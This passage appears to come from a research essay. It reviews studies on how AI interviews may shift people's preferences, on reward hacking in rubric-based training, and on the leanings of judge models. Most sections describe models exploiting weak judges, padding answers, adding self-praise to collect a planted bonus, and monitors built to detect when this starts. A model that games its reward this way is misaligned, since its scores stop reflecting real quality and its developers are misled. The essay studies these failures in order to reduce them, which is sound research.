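GATE's accuracy figures can't rule out a shift either, because the model predicted judgements that people made after the interview. An interviewer who asks only about endings may lead the editor to judge the test stories by their endings, and the model would then predict her well because the interview had made her more predictable. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on machine learning systems that shift people's behaviour in this way. Nothing in their results suggests that GPT-4 did so, but a developer who trained an interviewer to maximise its accuracy on real people would also be rewarding it for making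 them easier to predict.

### Changing views without trying to

Many experiments show that language models can persuade people when researchers instruct them to. A model conducting an interview has no such instruction, so experiments in which a model simply discusses a subject are more relevant.

The largest of these is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), in which 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for about ten minutes. Most discussed policy proposals, and a control group discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots. Some of that movement is ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely give the same number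 twice, but their views moved significantly more than the control group's.

Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift on each proposal with results from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The shifts tended to go in the same direction, but people's views spread further apart after talking to a model and moved closer together after the polls. The increase in spread was small and not significantly larger than in the control group, but it is another reason not to rely on averages alone.

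*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people's opinions moved much less. Those who chatted with a model changed their opinions by 0.12 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who read fixed statements. The margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so a modest effect remains possible. The models' positions moved 1.2 points towards those of the people they were talking to.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines something closer to deliberate persuasion. Its 300 participants judged moral dilemmas either without a model or with help from one that the researchers had given a duty-based or utilitarian outlook. The paper concludes that such models change people's moral judgements. This suggests that a biased interviewer might do the same, but it doesn't show whether a neutral one would.

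None of these experiments isolates the effect of which questions are asked. An interviewer who never offers an opinion still decides which considerations the editor thinks about, and the poster study suggests that whatever comes to mind gets extra weight. Wording may matter too. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), some participants complained that "in-depth" biased a survey question reworded by a model, though their complaint doesn't show that anyone's answer changed.

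### When a change is an improvement

Defenders of interviews can accept that questions change people but deny that this is always bad. If a question makes the editor notice that she has rejected every comic story for years without a good reason, her new view may be better than her old one. Wilson and colleagues agree that examining one's reasons could help with racial prejudice or a fear of public speaking. Slovic argues that people often work out a preference only when asked, and if the editor does this, she had no earlier preference for the interview to distort.

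Hewitt and colleagues treat influence as probably benign if its effects resemble those of a deliberative poll, though they warn that similar results don't prove people changed their minds for similar reasons. Nobody holds deliberative polls about short stories, so the assistant would have to look instead at what happens to the editor's new preference.

He could ask her again a few weeks later. If she has gone back to her old verdicts, as the poster owners seem to have done, the interview probably only distracted her. If she hasn't, he still can't be sure that she has improved, because people can hold on to a mistake for years. So he could show her the old and new verdicts side by side and ask which she stands by, without saying which came first, because people like to appear consistent.

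Her satisfaction with the outcome is harder to use. People tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, and the editor never finds out how she would have felt about printing the other story. Wilson and colleagues got around this by randomly assigning people to groups and comparing the groups' average satisfaction. The magazine has only one editor, so the assistant would have to interview her before some of her decisions, chosen at random, and see which decisions she regrets.

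### How inconsistency limits accuracy

The editor would sometimes contradict herself even if nobody interviewed her, which limits how accurate any method can appear. Suppose she accepts or rejects 100 stories, then judges them again a month later without remembering her first verdicts, and gives the same verdict on 82. A model that repeated her first verdicts would match 82% of her second ones.

A model that understood her perfectly might do better, depending on where her inconsistency comes from. If she has a usual verdict on every story and gives it 90% of the time, two verdicts on the same story agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a model that knows her usual verdicts is right 90% of the time. If she is instead certain about 64 stories and effectively tosses a coin for the other 36, her verdicts still agree on about 64 + 18 = 82 stories, but no model can expect to get more than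 82% right. With 82% agreement, the ceiling is always between 82% and 90%.

A method that predicts 78% of her verdicts may therefore be anywhere from four to twelve points below the highest accuracy possible. Developers who report accuracy without retesting anyone can't tell how much of the error comes from their method and how much comes from people answering inconsistently.

An interview can also change the limit on how well the editor's choices can be predicted. If it gives her a simple rule to follow, she will become more consistent and easier to predict, whether or not the rule reflects her taste. It might also make her less consistent. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis claim in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* that too much thinking makes preferences less consistent, though Dijksterhuis's poor replication record is a reason to want independent confirmation.

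### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would follow individuals and compare them with people whom nobody had questioned about their preferences. Several hundred readers could each judge 40 very short stories, saying whether they would want a magazine to print them. The researchers would then assign each reader at random to one of four activities of equal length:

- an interview by a model that asks mostly about endings
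- an interview by the same model, asking mostly about voice
- judging invented stories without giving reasons
- a chat with the model about travel.

Everyone would judge the 40 stories again that day, mixed with new ones, and once more a month later. If readers who talked about travel changed 18% of their verdicts the same day and those who were interviewed changed 30%, the interview would account for the extra 12 percentage points, even if the share of accepted stories stayed the same. If readers asked about endings began to favour stories with good endings, and those asked about voice did not, the choice of questions would have caused the shift. The results from the group that gave no reasons would show whether asking about invented cases is less likely to change preferences.

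The researchers would also have the model predict each reader's verdicts from both before and after the interview. If the interview only revealed a preference, the model should predict both sets about equally well. Clearly better predictions of the later verdicts would mean that the interview had helped create the preference.

Judging the stories first could commit readers to their verdicts and hide some of the change. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) similarly put a set of fixed questions after the moral dilemmas so that the questions couldn't influence the decisions, but acknowledges that the decisions could have influenced the answers. Some readers should therefore skip the first round of judging, so that researchers can check whether it made a difference.

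At the end, each reader would choose a book of stories to keep, and a month later the researchers would ask whether they were glad they chose it. For each verdict a reader had changed, the researchers would also show them the old and new versions in random order and ask which they now stood by. If interviewed readers kept their new verdicts, preferred them to the old ones, and were at least as happy with their books as the readers who had talked about travel, it would be hard to call the change an error.

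## What happens when a system is trained to maximise the score

Spangher and colleagues tested written criteria on texts by people who had never seen those criteria. A language model trained to maximise a rubric's score, however, shifts towards whatever scores highest, and its answers may soon look unlike any that the developer used to check the rubric. A rubric that ranked the earlier answers well can then fail on the new ones, as the magazine assistant's formula did once a writer knew what it rewarded.

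### Why a good ranking can be a bad target

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model this problem with a person who cares about several features of an outcome and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the conditions under which maximising such a proxy for long enough makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for the person. Spangher and colleagues cite the paper for the milder point that optimising an incomplete proxy can be worse than not optimising at all.

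For example, suppose an answer's coverage and concision always sum to 10, and its true value to a reader is √coverage + √concision, so the first few units of each matter most. The proxy score is coverage alone.

| Coverage (the proxy) | Concision | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If every answer people have written so far has a coverage of 5 or less, the proxy ranks those answers perfectly, because more coverage always means more value in that range. A developer who tested the proxy on them would find nothing wrong. If training then starts from an answer with a coverage of 3, the answers improve until coverage reaches 5, are no better than at the start when it reaches 7, and are much worse at 10. The proxy score rises throughout. The best possible gain is 0.09, while the final loss is 1.22.

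Value can't fall below 3.16 here because concision can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger result holds only if losing some feature can hurt the person without limit.

Adding concision to the proxy may not help. If the proxy weights coverage at 60% and concision at 40%, an answer with 5 of each scores 5, while one with 10 for coverage and 0 for concision scores 6. With equal weights, every split of those 10 points scores the same, so training doesn't favour any of them. A threshold would work better, such as rewarding coverage only while concision is at least 5, but someone has to know where to set it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the person update the proxy as the machine works, and find that this can lead to better outcomes.

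### Answers that fool the judge

A rubric can fail as a reward because the judge model misapplies the criteria, or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Any gap between the judge's marks and the panel's therefore comes from the judging, not the rubric.

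Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited at that check but not at the previous one. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel found that about two-thirds of what the model was newly earning credit for was missing from its responses. In larger versions of the model, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

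This share could rise even if the model were getting no better at fooling the judge, because chance errors will make up more of the new credits once real improvements run out. But the other measures also point to a problem. The panel's overall score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept climbing. Scores on HealthBench, the collection of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, followed a similar pattern. The model trained with the weak judge went from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then down to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. (The paper puts the first model's loss at a quarter of its gain, but the reported scores work out at about a fifth.) On these measures, much of the training with the weak judge was wasted, though the model still finished well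 above where it began.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. A judge at the magazine would make this mistake if it gave full marks to a surprising ending when the rubric also required the ending to follow from the story. In another 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or an answer on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges and barely changed during training.

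The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and both training judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15–21% that the panel rejected may have been correct. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger because it agreed with the experts less than the panel did.

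### Answers that satisfy an incomplete rubric

Better judging did not solve the second problem. The panel compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without them. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics, both on the study's own medical questions and on HealthBench.

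| Quality | Study's questions: before training | After | HealthBench: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

This resembles the example of coverage and concision. Training raised completeness by about one point but lowered concision by nearly three points and accuracy by almost one. The overall rating fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

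Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation based on what rubrics usually contain. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as listing at least three symptoms or advising the reader to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Training on such a rubric therefore rewards a model mainly for adding material, with little reward for checking or cutting it.

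The trained model's behaviour fit this account. The share of presence criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. When answers to a question came to satisfy more presence criteria, they also tended to contain more claims and more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to this increase, so the model probably made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

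This evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the model on rubrics that give more weight to errors and padding. HealthBench offers a partial check, since its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. The decline there was much milder. The panel reached a clear majority both with and without the rubrics on 718 pairs. When it judged those pairs without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 57% of them. That fits the explanation, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

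The judging without rubrics also relied on criteria. The instructions named the first five qualities in the table, asked for a rating on each before the overall one, and said that a short, accurate answer should beat a long list with several mistakes. The trained model's answers had those same faults. A reader who wanted an exhaustive answer might well have chosen differently, and no people judged the pairs. The check against experts covered the marking of single criteria, not overall preference. The researchers ran the training only once in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

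### A judge with a planted fault

Reward hacking is hard to study in ordinary training runs because nobody knows the true quality of the answers and a judge has many biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore give the judge a bias they chose themselves. In their test bed, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge finds a particular feature in the answer. The feature is either certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. For example, when praise is the feature, an answer with a rubric score of 0.6 gets 1.1 if it includes a line praising its thoroughness. The score without the bonus shows whether the answers are improving.

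The researchers planted each feature in turn while training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction following and on medical questions. The model exploited the fault in six of the eight settings. It never learned to add blessings to its instruction-following answers or to use the fixed layout in its medical ones, perhaps because each is rare in that setting.

The exploitation began much sooner in some cases than in others. The researchers calculated an odds ratio for each feature over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers were already more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the feature.

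| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio in early training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the model found a shortcut sooner when good answers already tended to use it. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces the shortcut along with the good answers that contain it, until the model has enough examples to discover the bonus. There were only six cases, but the model found the shortcuts in the same order when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. If they are right, plausible criteria are the most dangerous. Good stories often have strong openings, so a model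 trained on the assistant's formula would probably learn to overdo the opening long before it learned anything absurd.

Training with the planted faults also left the models less capable than training without them. Training without a fault raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1. The other two medical shortcuts left it at 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the score before training but well below 47.4. On a test of instruction following, training without a fault raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three models trained with faults scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

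### Rewarding a different part of the rubric each time

One remedy is to stop the model from relying on any single criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a new random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. The model writes several answers to each question, and all of them are scored on the same shortened rubric so that the comparison is fair. For example, a model might find that opening with a tidy list of bullet points always satisfies the criterion "well organised". If half the criteria are removed at each step, this trick earns reward only half the time.

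Yang and colleagues offer a statistical reason why randomly dropping criteria from the rubric should help, even though it removes useful criteria as often as exploitable ones. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 seven times in eight. The model therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that serves one criterion than from an answer that is better all round, and should learn the trick more slowly. The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

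They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to questions from two other collections, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. With the full rubric, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's percentage scores for that model.

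| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the model trained on the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the model trained with half the criteria removed each time still fell 16.4 points. The two models' peaks hardly differ, so a developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout.

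The smaller models usually benefited as well, though the best share of criteria to drop varied, and one model gained nothing in medicine from dropping half. Dropping 60% did slightly worse in medicine than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left. Each condition was run only once, so the differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and dropping two of them independently at 50% removes both a quarter of the time. Dropping them as a pair removes their shared requirement half the time, and this version scored better at every model size and in both subjects. An existing method does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% in medicine). Yang and colleagues suspect that it concentrates training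 pressure on the criteria the model is learning to game.

Dropout removes rubric lines at random, so it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If no line mentions concision, for example, concision never gets any weight. The stronger judge in these experiments also marked answers against rubrics, so we can learn little from its scores about faults that no rubric lists.

*Rubric Armor*, whose lead author is a different Yang, targets those faults by attacking and repairing each rubric before training begins. The repairs improved the criteria without adding many. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. The training results also give some sign that the models were not just padding their answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest rival method won slightly more of the raw comparisons on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%), but *Rubric Armor* was ahead once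 the test corrected for length (33.6% against 31.9%). The researchers call this "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking, which is fair, because the scores compare finished models and don't show whether a stronger judge's marks would have begun to fall with more training.

The two methods could work together, since one closes loopholes in advance and the other reduces what a system gains by exploiting those that remain. The combination would still depend on a model recognising the attacker's bad answers, which should be easier when an answer places Paris in Asia than when it is a competent but dull story.

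### Picking the best from a pool of stories

Medicine and science have facts that a panel can check. The closest test on fiction comes from Spangher and colleagues, who asked what happens when someone selects machine-written text by written criteria alone. For each prompt, three language models each wrote six texts, following a different set of instructions each time, such as casual or literary. The researchers added human-written texts for the same prompt to these 18 candidates. Two predictors then ranked all the texts. One used written criteria, and the other was the full model, which had learned from people's choices.

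On average, the full model's top story came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the criteria's top story came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria tended to reward escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model tended to reward rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

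The researchers interpret the difference in percentiles as a sign that selecting by stated criteria loses some of the unstated preference, while selecting by the full model keeps most of the stated part. This is plausible, because the full model can learn whatever the criteria measure, as well as things they can't. But no people rated the generated stories, so the test shows only that the two predictors disagree, and both could be wrong. The test also involved no training, and choosing the best of about 20 texts optimises for a score far less than thousands of rounds of rewriting to raise it.

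### Training against a judge without criteria

The history of preference models suggests that a proxy can have gaps to exploit even when it has no list of criteria. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, the large model's score rose, peaked and then declined as the optimisation continued. The rubric experiments later produced the same curve. To reduce the problem, researchers have since tried combining several reward models, averaging their weights and separating out the effect of length. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues state in the subtitle of a 2024 paper that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

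Gunjal and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues report the most direct results on language models that judge without criteria. Both groups found that training worked better when the judge had criteria. In the Viswanathan study, training against a judge without criteria left the model worse on all five benchmarks than before training.

These results favour written criteria, but they don't show that the model was exploiting the judge when the judge had none. Vague or erratic ratings would train a model badly even if it didn't exploit them. The checklist also did worse than a preference model on both tests of overall quality.

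The CHERRL experiments hint at how a judge without criteria can go wrong. Wang and colleagues also tested their hacked models on Arena-Hard, where a judge model picks the better of two answers. The model that had learned to praise itself in the instruction-following task won 10.5% of comparisons, against 10.3% for the untrained model and 8.5% for the one with clean training. Yet it had lost eight points on the instruction-following test. The researchers suggest that some of the hacked habits suit the pairwise judge. The differences on Arena-Hard are small, but a judge whose verdicts don't reflect an eight-point loss would make an unreliable reward.

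Mahmoud and colleagues' panel noticed the padding and the errors only when it put the rubrics away, but this is not good evidence for the other side, because nobody had trained a model to please that panel. A judge that isn't part of the reward is like the magazine's formula before any writer had seen it. If a developer trained a model on the panel's overall verdicts, the model would start to produce whatever those three judges overvalue, and their approval would become a less reliable sign of quality.

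The evidence therefore supports a narrower comparison, in which both kinds of proxy can fail under training. A rubric fails mostly by omission, and anyone can find what is missing by reading it, as counting the presence criteria showed. A judge without criteria can in principle penalise any fault it detects, including those nobody thought to list, but when it fails there are no written criteria to check for the gap.

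None of these experiments optimises equally hard against both kinds of proxy. A test that did would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with one copy scored by a judge using a rubric, another by the same judge without a rubric, and a third by a preference model. It would repeat each run several times and continue training well past the point where quality peaks. Throughout, people would compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Viswanathan and colleagues come closest, but their model learned from pairs of answers that the judge had already scored, so it had less chance to find loopholes than a model that writes new answers at every step. They also compare finished models, so their results can't show which proxy goes wrong first. For fiction, the test would have to use readers' preferences, and the full model that Spangher and colleagues built could serve as one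 of the rewards.

### Knowing when to stop

Much of the damage in these experiments came after an early peak, and stopping training near that peak would prevent it. The reward doesn't show when to stop. In every run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or very near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. A stronger judge can detect the peak but is expensive. Yang and colleagues say theirs cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps.

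Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that is easier to obtain, using the model being trained. They give it the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and the correlation between the two was at least 0.91. Given the medical rubrics, the untrained model already scored 0.75, about twice what any amount of training with the weak judge achieved without them.

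A developer can use the signal to detect when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not to detect that the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, yet that run produced the long answers that the panel disliked.

Wang and colleagues tried a different monitor, a language-model agent that reads the training records and looks for the step at which hacking began. It sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. Their best version compared early answers with late ones and then narrowed the range, placing five of the six onsets within 16 steps and the sixth within 82. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six, because a single answer with a self-satisfied tone doesn't look suspicious. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison can't show how often the agent would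 raise a false alarm. The agent also looked for one crude habit at a time, which is easier than spotting a gradual loss of subtlety.

The editor is probably the best available monitor for a model that writes stories. Every few hundred training steps, the assistant could give her a dozen pairs of stories, each with one from the current version and one from an earlier version, without saying which is which. When she starts to prefer the earlier ones, he should go back to the version that wrote them, even if the score has risen since.

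## Whose preferences a model's judgement expresses

Suppose the magazine's judge model picks the same story as the editor in 75 of 100 pairs. It may have learned her taste. It may instead be picking the story most readers would like, which is also her choice three times in four. Or it may favour a feature such as length, and the longer story happened to be the one she usually chose in this test.

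The assistant can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. If the judge expresses the editor's preference, its accuracy should fall when he swaps her record for another editor's, especially on stories where she disagrees with most people. If it expresses an average, her record should make little difference, and the judge should match a vote among many readers better than it matches her. The model's own habits show up when the verdict changes with something irrelevant, such as which story comes first in the prompt, or when the model keeps choosing a feature that people don't choose. A single judge's verdicts may well reflect more than one of these influences.

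### How a judge can match the majority and fail a minority

Imagine that ten readers compare the same 100 pairs of stories. They all agree on 60 pairs. Each of the other 40 pairs contrasts a surprise ending with an open one, and seven readers always prefer the surprise while three always prefer the open ending. A judge that sides with the seven agrees with the majority on every pair and with 880 of the 1,000 individual verdicts.

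If the same 120 dissenting verdicts came equally from all ten readers, each reader would disagree with the majority on 12 pairs.

| Source of the dissent | Agreement with the majority | Average agreement with a reader | Agreement with the worst-served readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers with a consistent taste | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| All ten readers equally | 100% | 88% | 88% |

A developer who reports only the first two figures can't tell these cases apart. If the editor is one of the three, the judge is wrong about every pair in which the endings differ, yet it would get the same excellent score on a larger test of the same kind. Reporting figures for each reader would expose the problem. Asking the readers again a month later would too, because those with a settled taste would mostly dissent on the same pairs, while those who had answered carelessly would not.

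### Agreement about what is interesting

The OMNI researchers assumed that language models pick up what people find interesting. Photographs offer a way to check this. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) first asked people and three models whether each of 1,000 Flickr photographs was interesting. Nearly all the answers were yes, so the high agreement between models and people reveals almost nothing about taste. GPT-4o matched the majority of people on 92.9% of the photographs, and Llama 3.2, which said yes even more often, matched them on 97.1%.

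Comparisons were more informative. Five people judged each of 2,500 pairs of photographs, and GPT-4o saw every pair in both orders. It chose whichever photograph came second on 36% of the pairs, so the researchers dropped those. It matched the majority's choice on 66.2% of the remaining pairs. That rate was 73.8% where at least four of the five people agreed and 56.5%, not far above guessing, where they split three to two. Counting the dropped pairs as coin tosses lowers the overall rate to about 60%. On pairs where at least four people agreed, choosing the photograph with more Flickr comments matched the majority 68.0% of the time.

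These results fit a judge that has learned something about common taste. Abdullahu and Grabner also tried to get GPT-4o to answer as different kinds of people, telling it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age groups. It gave identical answers under all eight descriptions, but they could compare only 116 of 500 pairs after removing those where the order changed its answer, and the remaining pairs were probably the most clear-cut. Other results look more like the model's own bias. It favoured vivid colours and action, and it agreed with people less than half the time on photographs of stage performances.

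A model can also match people's average for reasons that differ from theirs. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The squared correlation between a model's average interest ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. Between two random halves of the human group it was 0.72, so the best models matched the average about as well as anyone could expect. But a high correlation was easier to achieve because one problem was "What is 28 + 13?" and there were only 18 problems in total.

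The models' ratings varied less than people's. Turning one half of the human ratings into the other half would require moving them by an average of 9.5 points. By the same measure, 11 of the 12 models were 16 to 22 points from the human ratings. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to 9.1 points, but a pool with the right spread of opinions still doesn't show which person holds which opinion.

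Models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The squared correlation between the two was about 0.9 or higher for reasoning models and averaged 0.47 for individual people. Some of that gap may be noise, since each person rated a problem only once. A judge that rates difficulty instead of interest will do well as long as the interesting problems are also the hard ones.

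Mishra and colleagues then had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones and asked 30 other people to rate the rest. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at judging these. If anything they were worse, but with about a dozen models the correlation of −0.45 could easily be chance. Even the best judge's ratings of the machine-written problems had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings. The magazine could have the same problem if it tested a judge on human submissions and then used it to reward machine-written stories.

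### How much of a standard people share

If people's tastes hardly differed, an average would serve everyone. Gangloff estimates the differences for theorems. He splits the weights that each group of mathematicians gives to features of a theorem into a part common to all the groups and a deviation of the group's own. He then calculates how much predictive power survives when he drops the deviation:

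share = (AUC with common weights − 0.5) / (AUC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

For the main results that contributors mark in Mathlib, the share is (0.758 − 0.5)/(0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors do have their own tastes, but these are small compared with the common weights. They are also stable. Gangloff estimated each author's deviation twice, from separate halves of their papers, and the two estimates agreed four to six times as closely as estimates from random papers in the author's main field. His method can detect only tastes that its features can express, so it would miss, for example, a fondness for witty proofs.

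Even when preferences are largely shared, a common standard can fail some groups. When Gangloff applied Mathlib's common weights to Metamath, another library of computer-checked proofs, they worked well for a list of famous theorems but failed for results that the community had named, but not after a person, mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. The weights tended to rank these below ordinary results, with an AUC of 0.416, while weights fitted to Metamath's own choices reached 0.691. As with the three readers who prefer open endings, the shared standard reversed a group's consistent preference.

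### Leanings that belong to the model

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied models' own leanings in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, using choices with no right answer. Five models, mostly small ones, picked one item from each pair of numbers, baby names or invented cities. They compared about 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question.

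The five models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. Four of them favoured names beginning with a vowel, choosing them over other names about three times in four. Most also favoured soft sounds like those in "bouba" over sharp ones like those in "kiki", two nonsense words used in psychology. All five favoured names that were popular for babies born in 2020, but that leaning may well come from people, since parents chose those names. Blumer and colleagues did not have people make the same choices for comparison, so their results show that the leanings are stable but not always where they come from. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, a habit that is easier to attribute to the model.

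Changing the question's wording strengthened some leanings and weakened others by more than chance could explain. When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name or city that came first in the alphabet, an understandable misreading. But asking for its "preferred option" also sometimes gave unusual results, for no obvious reason. An assistant who tests his judge with one wording therefore can't assume the results hold for others.

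Another problem arises when the same model lists the options and ranks them. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented the cities theme by theme, listing Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell in a row. When it later compared the cities, it favoured some themes, such as mythology, and disfavoured others, such as medieval trades, under almost every wording. If the magazine had one model suggest twenty plots and pick the best, the winner might depend a good deal on which themes the model happened to list.

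A leaning matters most when the user has left something open. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments described only by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent. They assume that a model values an investment at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. All 12 models disliked risk, but the estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, nearly a fourfold difference. Suppose one investment returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. The lower β values them at 6.6 and 7.8, so the riskier one wins. The higher β values them at 2.7 and −3.6, and the safer one wins. An investor who didn't mention risk would get a different portfolio depending on the model. The company behind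 the model is a poor guide, because estimates also differ within families (0.009 for the smaller Llama 3.1 and 0.005 for the larger).

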